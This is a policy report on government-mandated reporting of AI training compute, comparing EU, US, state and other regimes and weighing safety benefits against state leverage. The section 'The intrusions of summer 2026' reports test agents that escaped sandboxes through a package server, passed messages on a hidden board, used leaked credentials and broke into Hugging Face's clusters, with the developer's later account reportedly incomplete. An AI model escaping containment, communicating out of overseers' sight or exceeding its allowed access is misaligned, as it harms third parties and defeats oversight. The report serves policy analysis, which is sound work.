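# Mandatory reporting of AI training compute to governments: safety benefits and state leverage

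## What is training compute, and what does it mean to report it?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have used this number to decide which AI developers must give the government information. The duty usually applies above a set amount of training compute, called a compute threshold. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, compares the two best-known thresholds: 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in a US executive order of October 2023. President Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but much of the vocabulary of compute reporting still comes from it.

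### Operations, chips and data centres

Most current AI models are neural networks, which use very large sets of numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In training, a developer runs data through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The first stage, pre-training, uses a large and varied body of text or other material, and later stages such as fine-tuning fit the model to particular tasks. Running the finished model is called inference. Answering one question takes a tiny fraction of the operations used in training, but a popular model answers questions for hundreds of millions of people, so inference can eventually use more operations in total than training did.

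The split between training and inference varies by company. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) held that most AI compute went to inference. It cited figures from Google, which put inference at 60% of its machine-learning energy use in 2019 to 2021, and from Amazon's cloud business, which put it at 90% of its workload. Both companies run services for very large numbers of users. The split can be quite different at a company that mainly builds frontier models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that, according to one such lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Not all of that 73% is training, since a lab also runs experiments and uses its own models internally, so a figure for training compute covers only part of what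 a developer's chips do.

AI chips are specialised processors that perform many simple calculations at once. One chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so owners use fast networking to connect thousands of them into a cluster that works as a single system. Clusters are housed in data centres, which are industrial buildings with large supplies of power and cooling. Sastry and colleagues calculated that a cluster Amazon had recently announced, with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

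FLOP is a total count of floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with a fractional part), while FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. US texts tend to use just "operations", to include integer arithmetic as well.

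The executive order (Federal Register, 2023) set a threshold of 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. A cluster exactly at that threshold, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the model threshold. Real clusters run below their maximum, so they would take longer. The total also depends on which operations are counted. Some estimates include only the final pre-training run, while the EU includes everything from generating synthetic data to fine-tuning.

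A compute report involves three parties. The developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model. The compute provider owns data centres and rents computing power to others; outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that market. Google is both a developer and a provider. The regulator receives the report and is part of a government that also collects taxes, buys technology and runs an army.

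### Four properties of compute

An AI model depends on data, algorithms and skilled people as well as on chips. Regulators have focused on chips because, according to Sastry and colleagues, compute is easier to detect, restrict and measure than the other inputs, and its supply chain is more concentrated.

Large data centres are detectable because of their size. One can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and its builder needs permits and a grid connection. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) argue that nobody can acquire or use tens of thousands of advanced chips inconspicuously. The longer paper that the three wrote with Sastry qualifies this claim, because an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and most large data centres hold general-purpose machines that have nothing to do with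 AI. An analyst who correctly identifies a data centre from a satellite image still learns only that the building exists. The practical case for reporting is that someone has to ask the operators to find out what runs inside.

Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it from the network. It is also rivalrous, since capacity that one user occupies is unavailable to anyone else. By contrast, anyone can easily copy data and algorithms once they are public. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

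Quantifying compute is mostly a matter of counting chips. Each chip model has a published speed, memory and communication bandwidth, so an inspector can estimate what a cluster can do from the number and type of its chips. Talent has no comparable measure, because a scientist's citation count depends on field and age. Civil liberties also rightly restrict how closely a government may track people.

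A few firms control several steps of the chip supply chain. TSMC of Taiwan had about 90% of the contract market for chips at the most advanced sizes in 2020, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them. Nvidia's share of data-centre graphics chips was above 90% in the sources that Sastry and colleagues used, which date from 2021 to 2023. These shares may have changed since. Having so few sellers makes it easier for a regulator to find out who has bought chips.

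The same paper rates compute high on all four properties but rates a trained model low on detectability and quantifiability, although the model is what regulators worry about. Compute reporting is in that sense an indirect method, in which governments monitor computing because models are hard to detect and measure.

Detectability and excludability are just as useful to anyone who wants to take compute. Detectability contributes to observability, meaning how accurately an authority can know the amount, location and use of a resource. Excludability contributes to appropriability, meaning how easily someone can take a resource from its holder after finding it. Taking over a cluster gives a government the computing power and deprives the developer of it, whereas copying a model leaves the developer with the original. Heim and colleagues call compute governance a "double-edged sword" for similar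 reasons, and warn that central control over compute could tempt regulators, governments and companies to abuse it.

### Five kinds of compute report

A compute report is any information about computing power that a developer or compute provider must give to a public authority. The term covers several quite different documents. The executive order required some of them, and the US Commerce Department's proposed rule to carry out the order (Federal Register, 2024) added dates and definitions. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a newer kind.

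| Kind of report | Who files it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a planned run | Developer | In its 15 April filing, a company lists a training run above 10^26 operations that it plans to carry out before 15 October. |
| Total of a finished run | Developer | A company tells the regulator that its new model took, say, 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. |
| Cluster inventory | Owner of the chips | A company gives the location and total computing power of each large cluster it holds. |
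| Provider's report on its customers | Compute provider | A cloud company names a foreign customer that is using its chips for a very large training run. |
| Allocation disclosure | Developer | A company states that 64% of its compute went to research on more capable models, 19% to serving customers and 7% stood idle. |

Reporting the total compute used in a finished training run helps a regulator guess how capable the model may be, but by then the chips may already be in use for something else. If a company reports a planned run, the regulator can ask about security or testing while there is still time to change the plans. The government also learns that the company expects to be using a large number of chips in the coming months.

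A cluster inventory lists existing machines and their locations. It reveals little about any particular model, since the same cluster can train one large system, run hundreds of small experiments or serve customers. A safety regulator would use the inventory mainly to check other figures and to spot companies that could soon cross a threshold. An official who wanted to requisition computing power would find it the most useful of the five documents.

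A provider's report gives the regulator a second source. According to Heim, a provider can detect use above a threshold from aggregate data, without seeing the model's design or training data. Network activity can also indicate the type of work. Heim and colleagues point out that a cluster serving customers needs constant internet traffic, whereas training clusters usually read data stored on site. The executive order called for such reports only when the customer was foreign.

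Allocation disclosure reveals the most about a company's affairs. Dean and Larsen propose that each company log every workload in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour), sort the log into categories and publish each category's share about every two weeks, with an outside auditor to check the figures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar breakdown by pre-training, later training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and outside use, and describes it as fairly feasible because companies probably track these things already to control costs. Sorting the workloads is the hard part, because one experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, and the label the company chooses changes the published percentages.

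An allocation figure also gives some idea of how much computing power a company could redirect. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves among research, model development, customers and internal use. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that some of its infrastructure could be poorly suited to its needs if they change, so not every chip is equally useful for other work.

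### Reports to a regulator and reports to the public

A company can report a figure to a regulator without making it public. Developers once routinely published the training compute of their models, but Heim writes that by 2024 they did so less often, probably because the number helps competitors. Under the 2024 proposal, companies would have reported in confidence. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president survey industry and direct companies' production for national defence, bars officials from publishing such information unless the president finds that withholding it would harm national defence.

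Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, give reasons for keeping details of compute allocation confidential. Publishing them could expose a company's research strategy or alert rivals to a new training run long before release. If the figures showed a company moving compute from customers to its own AI research, competitors might feel they had to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and sending the sensitive details to regulators, or to third parties bound by non-disclosure agreements. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* leans towards publishing information about automated AI research, because outside experts could then study the trends and improve the policy response.

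In both positions, the main drawback of disclosure is that information leaks to competitors. Neither accounts for a company's exposure to the government itself. A confidential report protects a developer from its rivals and the press, but the official who reads it may work for a government that wants something from the company. Publication lets outsiders see what the government sees. Sastry and colleagues note that a regulator's store of compute reports would also be a prime target for espionage.

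### Extraction, capture and leverage

A government might use what it learns for extraction, state capture or state leverage. Extraction is taking value from the holder of a resource through a tax, fee, forced sale, requisition or compelled service. State capture of a resource goes further, because an authority gains control of the resource or its owner. In regulatory capture, by contrast, an industry controls its regulator. State leverage is a government's ability to make a company comply by threatening to harm its interests. The threat can work even if the government never carries it out.

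In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. President Trump and the defence secretary set out a six-month phase-out of the government's use of Anthropic's tools, and a federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". The government already had leverage as a customer and needed no compute report to use it, so the relevant question is how much leverage reporting would add.

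Under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, one quarterly filing would have served both safety and defense. In the Federal Register, the department said it needed the reports to learn about dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and about how companies tested their models. It also said the government must be ready to act so that American companies' models are "available to the defense industrial base", which required knowing who was building such models or had the hardware to do so. The central question about compute reporting is whether warning of dangerous models is worth giving governments leverage over the companies that report.

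## Why would a government want to know about large training runs?

A leading AI model takes months to train, and its developer plans the work well before it starts. During that time, the company knows that a more capable model is probably coming, but the government may not. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that until recently governments learned of a cutting-edge model only when the developer announced it or chose to tell them earlier. The main safety argument for compute reporting is that it would inform officials early enough to act.

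### From notice to avoided harm

Suppose a developer tells a regulator in March that it will start a very large training run in May and expects to finish in September. The regulator can use those six months to arrange for its own experts or outside testers to check the model for dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping someone make a biological weapon. If the tests go badly, it can press the developer to delay the release, limit access or add safeguards. It can also warn the people who would have to deal with the model's effects, such as those who run hospital networks or maintain widely used software.

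Early notice also matters for securing the weights, because anyone who copies them has the whole model. The developer therefore needs protections in place before the run begins, and Heim gives this as a reason to use a measure that companies can calculate in advance. Belfield reports that in 2024 no AI company met the third of five levels on a security scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably stop cybercrime groups and disloyal employees.

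In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of vulnerabilities in critical internet infrastructure. According to an analysis by Jimmy Farrell, summarised in The EU AI Act Newsletter, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, published thorough tests of the model's hacking abilities within six days, and the British government then wrote to business leaders. Farrell adds that the British approach still depends on developers' goodwill. A company that wanted to avoid the tests could have chosen not to tell the government about its model, and a reporting duty would remove that option.

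A report achieves little if the regulator can't follow it up. Testers need access to the model, and the EU has had trouble getting it. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had struggled for months to obtain some frontier models, including Mythos. Since 2 August the office has had legal powers to demand documents and model access, order corrective measures and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). But its staff is small for the job. The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models, while a Commission official put the safety team at 38 of the office's 145 staff (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

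A regulator may also find a danger and have no authority to act on it. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. The White House had no specific legal power to block a model and no stated criteria for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that would have hurt its relationship with the government. Officials apparently had both a safety concern and an interest in the government's own supply. They worried that the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong hands, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both more customers and the government.

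One reason a government would want to know about large training runs is to warn defenders early enough for them to act. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) gives the common estimate that openly downloadable models trail the best closed ones by three to six months. If a regulator learns what a frontier model can do only on the day of its release, software maintainers have roughly that long to fix the flaws before anyone can download a comparable tool. Notice at the start of training would add the months of the run itself, but the early warning would necessarily be vague because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.

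For all of these steps, a regulator needs to know who is training, roughly how large the run is and when it will end. It needs an inventory of computing clusters only to catch large runs that nobody has declared, which is why Belfield wants reports on data centres.

### Models that stay inside the company

Many product rules apply when a company puts a product on the market. But an AI developer can make extensive use of a model before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, by having it write code, run experiments or help train its successor. Outsiders can steal an unreleased model's weights, and the model can do damage from inside the company's network if it has access to the right systems. A reporting duty triggered by the number of operations used in training covers such a model, whatever the company plans to do with it.

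It is unclear how far release-based rules apply before a model is released. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the EU's AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests under real-world conditions. The specialists it cites think the Act does not apply to incidents in pre-market testing, while a Commission official thinks it can apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, cites a legal study which concludes that the Act covers models a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out what the duties mean in practice.

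Proposals for incident reporting can have the same gap. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, recommends a system in which developers and users report harmful events after deployment. Such a system may not cover an event during internal testing.

A regulator notified of a training run learns that a model will exist, but not how the developer will later use it. The developer might leave the model unused on a server, or run thousands of copies with access to its own research systems. The number of training operations would be the same in both cases.

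### How closely compute tracks capability

The case so far assumes that a very large training run is likely to produce a dangerous model. Researchers have good evidence for part of that assumption. They measure a model's error on data it has not seen before, a quantity called loss, and find that it falls in a regular way as training compute grows alongside the size of the model and its dataset. These regularities are called scaling laws. In simplified form, the relationship is

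L = a × C^−b

where L is the loss, C is training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. With b at 0.05, for illustration, ten times as much compute would multiply the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. A second cut of 11% would take another factor of ten. This is why developers increase compute by multiples from one generation to the next, and why thresholds are written as powers of ten.

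The predictions have held up in at least one important case. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites OpenAI's report that a curve fitted to smaller models accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten thousand times as much as GPT-2.

Loss is a technical score, however, and a regulator cares about what the model can do. The same law-journal article finds that practical abilities also rise with compute, but unevenly. Some appear suddenly, and later fine-tuning can add others for a small fraction of the original compute. A regulator therefore cannot tell from a figure of, say, 3 × 10^26 operations whether a model can hack into a bank, but can infer that it is probably at least as capable as earlier models that took much less compute and may have abilities its developer has not yet noticed.

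The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can estimate compute before training, which they have reason to do for their own budgets. Bommasani and colleagues compare thresholds based on the developer (such as its number of employees), cost (including compute), the model's test results and the model's impact (such as its number of users). They prefer a threshold that matches the aim of the rule, so a rule about hacking would ideally use tests of hacking. But test results are available only after training, and user numbers only after release. Bommasani and colleagues add that there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring compute and that the data centre's operator may be able to check the figure.

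It also lists five deficits of compute thresholds. Different kinds of models use vastly different amounts of compute. More efficient algorithms can quickly make a threshold out of date. Compute is a weak predictor of risk because it doesn't reflect how a company distributes a model or how people adopt it. Developers are moving computation from training to inference. Finally, newer techniques such as synthetic data and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) make compute harder to count. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute thresholds should not be used alone and may work best as an initial filter, an easy way to find developers that deserve a closer look.

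### How far the filter argument goes

Defenders of compute thresholds respond to nearly every objection by arguing that the thresholds are a filter for deciding what to examine first. Heim compares the thresholds to rules that sort vehicles by weight or buildings by height. A tall building is not necessarily dangerous, but an inspector who cannot visit every building has good reason to start with the tall ones. The argument is stronger against some objections than others.

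*Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, describes several more efficient algorithms that need fewer operations. Mixture-of-experts models send each input through only part of the network. Griffin, a Google DeepMind design, performed about as well as comparable models despite training on less than a sixth as much text. If such improvements halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 6 × 10^24 in four years, below both the US and EU thresholds.

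Heim replies that the threshold does not have to fall as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. The largest developers use those algorithms too, so the most capable models should still be among the largest. Testing them shows officials what smaller developers will be able to build later, and by then society may have adapted to those abilities. This argument is persuasive if the government uses the interval to prepare, but less so for an ability that stays dangerous however long the warning, such as substantial help with a biological weapon.

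A system that handles video can use far more compute than one that handles text without being more dangerous, and a small model that specialises in biology can be worrying at a size that would be unremarkable for a chatbot. The 2023 US executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. But the main advantage of a general threshold was that officials did not have to know in advance which specialty to worry about, and special thresholds lose that advantage.

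The filter argument deals well with large but harmless models. If crossing the compute threshold leads first to a closer look rather than straight to heavy obligations, the developer files a notice, the regulator asks a few questions and the matter ends there. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn fear that heavy obligations would lead developers to avoid compute-hungry designs, or to stop training just short of the threshold and release a more error-prone model. Heim thinks that a developer that deliberately stayed under the threshold would fall behind its competitors, because a real advance usually takes about ten times the compute of the previous generation.

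A developer can improve someone else's model with little extra compute. Heim estimates that improvements after the main training run can raise performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^25 operations would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26, which is above the US figure. Heim suggests setting the threshold low enough to leave a margin for such gains, though he doubts that they could replace several generations of scaling. Distillation is harder to allow for, because the smaller model gets abilities from a larger one whose training compute isn't counted in the smaller model's total. New York's legislators included distilled models in their definition for this reason.

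A developer can also get better results from a finished model by using more computation at inference, when the model runs. The model can reason for longer, or it can attempt a problem many times and the developer can keep the best attempt. Ansari gives the example of an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in a model that uses more computation at inference. Ansari also compares the EU's AI Act, the rescinded US order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and finds that none of them attaches any duty to inference.

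Ansari still considers training thresholds useful for a first screening, but also wants controls on how companies run their models. Those controls would be more intrusive. A regulator that monitors training follows a few large jobs a year. Monitoring inference would mean dealing with enormous numbers of individual requests, many of which contain private information about the people who made them, so a government could learn much more than how risky a model is.

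The argument that the threshold is only a first filter therefore works better against false alarms than against misses. Later tests can clear a harmless model that crosses the line, but a dangerous model that stays below it is never tested. A regulator needs some other way to cover such a model. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model on other grounds, including its test results and number of users, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that the threshold misses. Both routes depend on someone outside the company noticing the model, which is unlikely if the company has never released it.

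### The intrusions of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and datasets. The case is a useful test of the argument for reporting large training runs, because the model mainly responsible was large, dangerous and unreleased, and reporting is supposed to cover such models.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May and June the company was training several research models it did not plan to release. Its engineers ran the models as agents, able to take a series of actions on a computer, inside sandboxes meant to cut them off from the internet and from one another. The agents could still install software through an internal package server. On 12 May one left a note there for other agents, and agents gradually came to use the server as a message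 board. On 26 May an agent used the server to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. They rebuilt the server, and testing resumed.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on these tasks found new ways out of the sandbox, rebuilt the message board and looked for the answers elsewhere. On 10 July they found login credentials for Hugging Face that users had exposed by accident. Over the next two days they exploited previously unknown flaws and gained administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion a day later and announced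 it on 21 July.

Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. Hardwareluxx reports that a configuration error had left those tests connected to the internet, and that the models got in through weak passwords and unprotected access points.

A regulator could have learned in the spring, from a notice of a planned run, that OpenAI was training another large model. OpenAI has not published the training compute of the model behind the intrusion, so it is unclear whether the run would have crossed a threshold. The company describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using, but in its first announcement OpenAI (2026) called it "even more capable" than Sol. If "scale" refers to training compute, a regulator comparing the two figures would have seen nothing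 unusual about the more dangerous model.

Much of the relevant computation took place after training. OpenAI says the models used substantial inference compute to find a way to the internet, and it added in a later account that agents using very large amounts of reasoning effort drove most of the incident. By sharing discoveries on the message board, the agents also pooled the computing power of tests that were meant to be separate. None of the regimes in Ansari's comparison attaches a duty to this kind of computation.

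| What a regulator would have needed to know | Best source | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI was training a large model for internal use | Notice of a planned run, if above the threshold | Before training began |
| The package server gave agents a possible route to the internet | Inspection of the test set-up | Before testing began |
| The model could find and combine unknown software flaws | Evaluation | During or after training |
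| Agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet | Incident report | Late May |
| Agents had broken into Hugging Face | Incident report | 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection |

At most, a compute report could have prompted a regulator to ask the right questions in advance, such as how OpenAI intended to contain the model, whether it would switch off safeguards during tests and who would watch the agents. Those questions would have helped only if the regulator already had standards for containment and staff who could judge the answers. OpenAI's own engineers had far better access than any official and still missed the flaw in the package server.

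The harm in this incident happened during a test, which also complicates the idea that notice leads to testing and testing prevents harm. OpenAI had reduced the model's safeguards to measure the full extent of its hacking abilities. That is a reasonable way to run such an evaluation, but it is also why the evaluation needs strong isolation. A regulator that asks for more tests of dangerous abilities should expect some of the danger to arise during testing.

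Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that Europe "learned of it from a corporate blog," The Next Web reported. But a Commission spokesman confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had sent a notification, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. Commission officials also said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them privately before the incidents became public, The Indian Express reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

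The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI told the Commission and nobody told Parliament. OpenAI identified its own agents as the intruders on 20 July and announced this in a blog post on 21 July, so the Commission had at most a day's notice. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Benifei's complaint fairly describes how little time European officials had, but they would not have learned of the intrusion any sooner from a compute report.

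Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reports that the Commission later found the companies' voluntary statements insufficient and asked for information on security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of model use. By October, Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, described an AI Office investigation of both firms, while lawyers disputed whether the Act extended that far. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required the Hugging Face intrusion to be reported but may not require this for future incidents.

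Unlike compute reports, one company's incident report can lead another to check its own records, as Anthropic apparently did. But a company cannot report what it has not noticed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* describes how an independent researcher in Germany found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. OpenAI says it had disclosed the 13 May event, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond what the company's August report described. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had made them public. Bommasani and colleagues warn that in other fields, compliance with incident reporting can be low even when it is mandatory.

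After the intrusion, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called on developers to log such events systematically and investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A government that wanted to require this would first have to decide which developers to include. Training compute is a practical basis for that decision because the regulator can use it to identify those developers before anything goes wrong.

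## What do governments now require developers to report?

Most laws with a compute threshold use it to determine which companies must publish safety plans or report incidents. They don't require developers to report their compute, so the government may never see the figure. Among the main regimes in force in December 2026, only the European Union's clearly requires developers to tell a regulator about a model's training compute. The United States came close in 2024 to a broader system that would have required regular reports on planned models and existing clusters, but the rule wasn't yet final when President Trump revoked the order behind it.

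The main laws and proposals compare as follows.

| Regime | Trigger | Report and recipient | Does it include compute? | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department proposal (2024) | Model above 10^26 operations, or cluster of at least 10^20 operations per second | Quarterly notice of current and planned activity, then answers to questions; Commerce Department | Yes | $10,000 fine or a year in prison | Never took effect |
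| EU AI Act | General-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP | Notice within two weeks; European Commission | Yes | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Model above 10^26 operations; some duties also require revenue above $500 million | Safety incidents and summaries of risk from internal use; Office of Emergency Services | No | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
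| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Safety incidents and company details; Department of Financial Services | No | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | System of at least 10^26 FLOP | Results of safety measures; Ministry of Science and ICT | Not as a separate report | 30 million won (about $20,000) for disobeying a corrective order | In force since 22 January 2026, with a grace period for fines |
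| China, generative AI measures | Public service that can influence opinion | Security assessment and algorithm filing; Cyberspace Administration | No compute threshold | Suspension of the service | In force since August 2023 |
| US FRONTIER Act | Model above 10^26 operations, with further tiers by revenue and spending | Registration and safety incidents; Commerce Department | Only that the developer has crossed the threshold | $1 million per violation per day | In committee |
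| Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint | Model of at least 10^26 FLOP and $100 million a year spent on training | Quarterly figures on automated AI research; federal regulator | Yes, as shares of compute | Penalties for knowingly false statements | Proposal by an advocacy group |

### The American plan of 2023 and 2024

In Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to collect information on AI models and computing clusters. A company developing a potential "dual-use foundation model" had to report on its work continually. The term meant a large, broadly trained model that was good, or could easily become good, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

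The order's thresholds applied until the department replaced them. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training, so a reportable cluster would have needed about 100,000 of them. Amazon's cluster of 20,000 H100s would have been well below that threshold.

The department gave the work to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs its export controls. The bureau tested the questions in a pilot survey in 2024 and proposed a permanent scheme that September in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). Each quarter, a company would tell the bureau whether it had trained a model or acquired a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to do so within six months. The bureau would then send the company questions to answer within 30 days, and could follow up if the answers were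 unclear.

The questions would have gone far beyond compute. The bureau could have asked about the company's training plans, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them, and what it had found in red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model. It could also have asked for other information about safety, reliability or national security. A company that crossed the threshold would have faced a fairly open-ended inquiry, and the compute figure would probably have been one of the easier things to provide.

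The legal basis was the Defense Production Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) explains that the act lets the president require reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. The bureau had long used this power to survey defence suppliers. It justified extending the surveys to AI developers by noting that manufacturers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers and spy satellites already used AI models. It added that the act treats the international competitiveness of American industry as part of the country's ability to defend itself.

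Wilfully refusing to answer such a survey is a crime under the act, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on chips, though its executives would presumably take the threat of prosecution more seriously.

The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment on the proposed rule. Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, and by February 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security had still not issued a final rule. Another Commerce proposal, from January 2024, would have made American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained certain large models, but the department had not finalized it either when Biden left office.

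The bureau does not appear to have published the results of the pilot survey, even as totals, or to have said whether it kept the companies' answers. A company that answered in early 2024 may therefore have told the government about its plans under one president without knowing how officials under the next would use the information.

The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act. As long as Congress keeps renewing the act, a later administration could revive the survey without a new law. The questions are already written, but officials would have to redo much of the administrative work.

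### Europe's notification duty

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if it takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The Act then treats it as a model with systemic risk, meaning a risk that could spread widely because of the model's reach or abilities. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 is above this threshold but reaches only a fifth of the US figure.

Article 52 of the act gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission, starting when the model crosses the threshold or when the developer knows that it will. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission told companies to estimate total training compute before a large pre-training run begins. A developer that calculates on 1 March that its next model will take 3 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore notify the Commission by 15 March, even if training will last until the autumn.

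The European notice covers planned training runs as well as finished ones. The US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on developers' plans for the next six months. In Europe, a developer must notify the Commission of a run once it has a firm enough estimate of its training compute, and a company still choosing between several designs could reasonably argue that it does not have one yet.

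The notice must show that the model meets the condition, normally by giving the compute estimate. The developer can add an argument that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, or the developer makes none, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

The act also requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that covers the computing power used in training, the training time and the energy consumed, and to give it to the AI Office on request. The Commission's guidelines suggest 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, so this duty applies to many models that are far too small to require notification. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless their model poses systemic risk.

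A company that modifies someone else's model can also become responsible for it. The guidelines set the usual threshold at a third of the compute used to train the original model. A developer that spent 2 × 10^24 FLOP fine-tuning a 10^25 FLOP model would be below that threshold. This leaves a fairly large gap, because changes made after training can improve a model considerably and use little compute.

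The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets, but it does not appear to have published any of the notifications. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether companies notify on time or how accurate their estimates are. OpenAI's July 2026 notification was about the Hugging Face intrusion, not a training run.

The duty to notify has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring it until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It used those powers on 29 August to send its first formal requests for information, which came in two sets, according to an analysis on the legal commentary website Mondaq. One set covered model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, reportedly confirmed that they included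 developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

Going by the Commission's description, neither set was mainly about compute. But the Commission can formally request any documentation the act requires, including the compute figure. A company that ignores the request or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself, order changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

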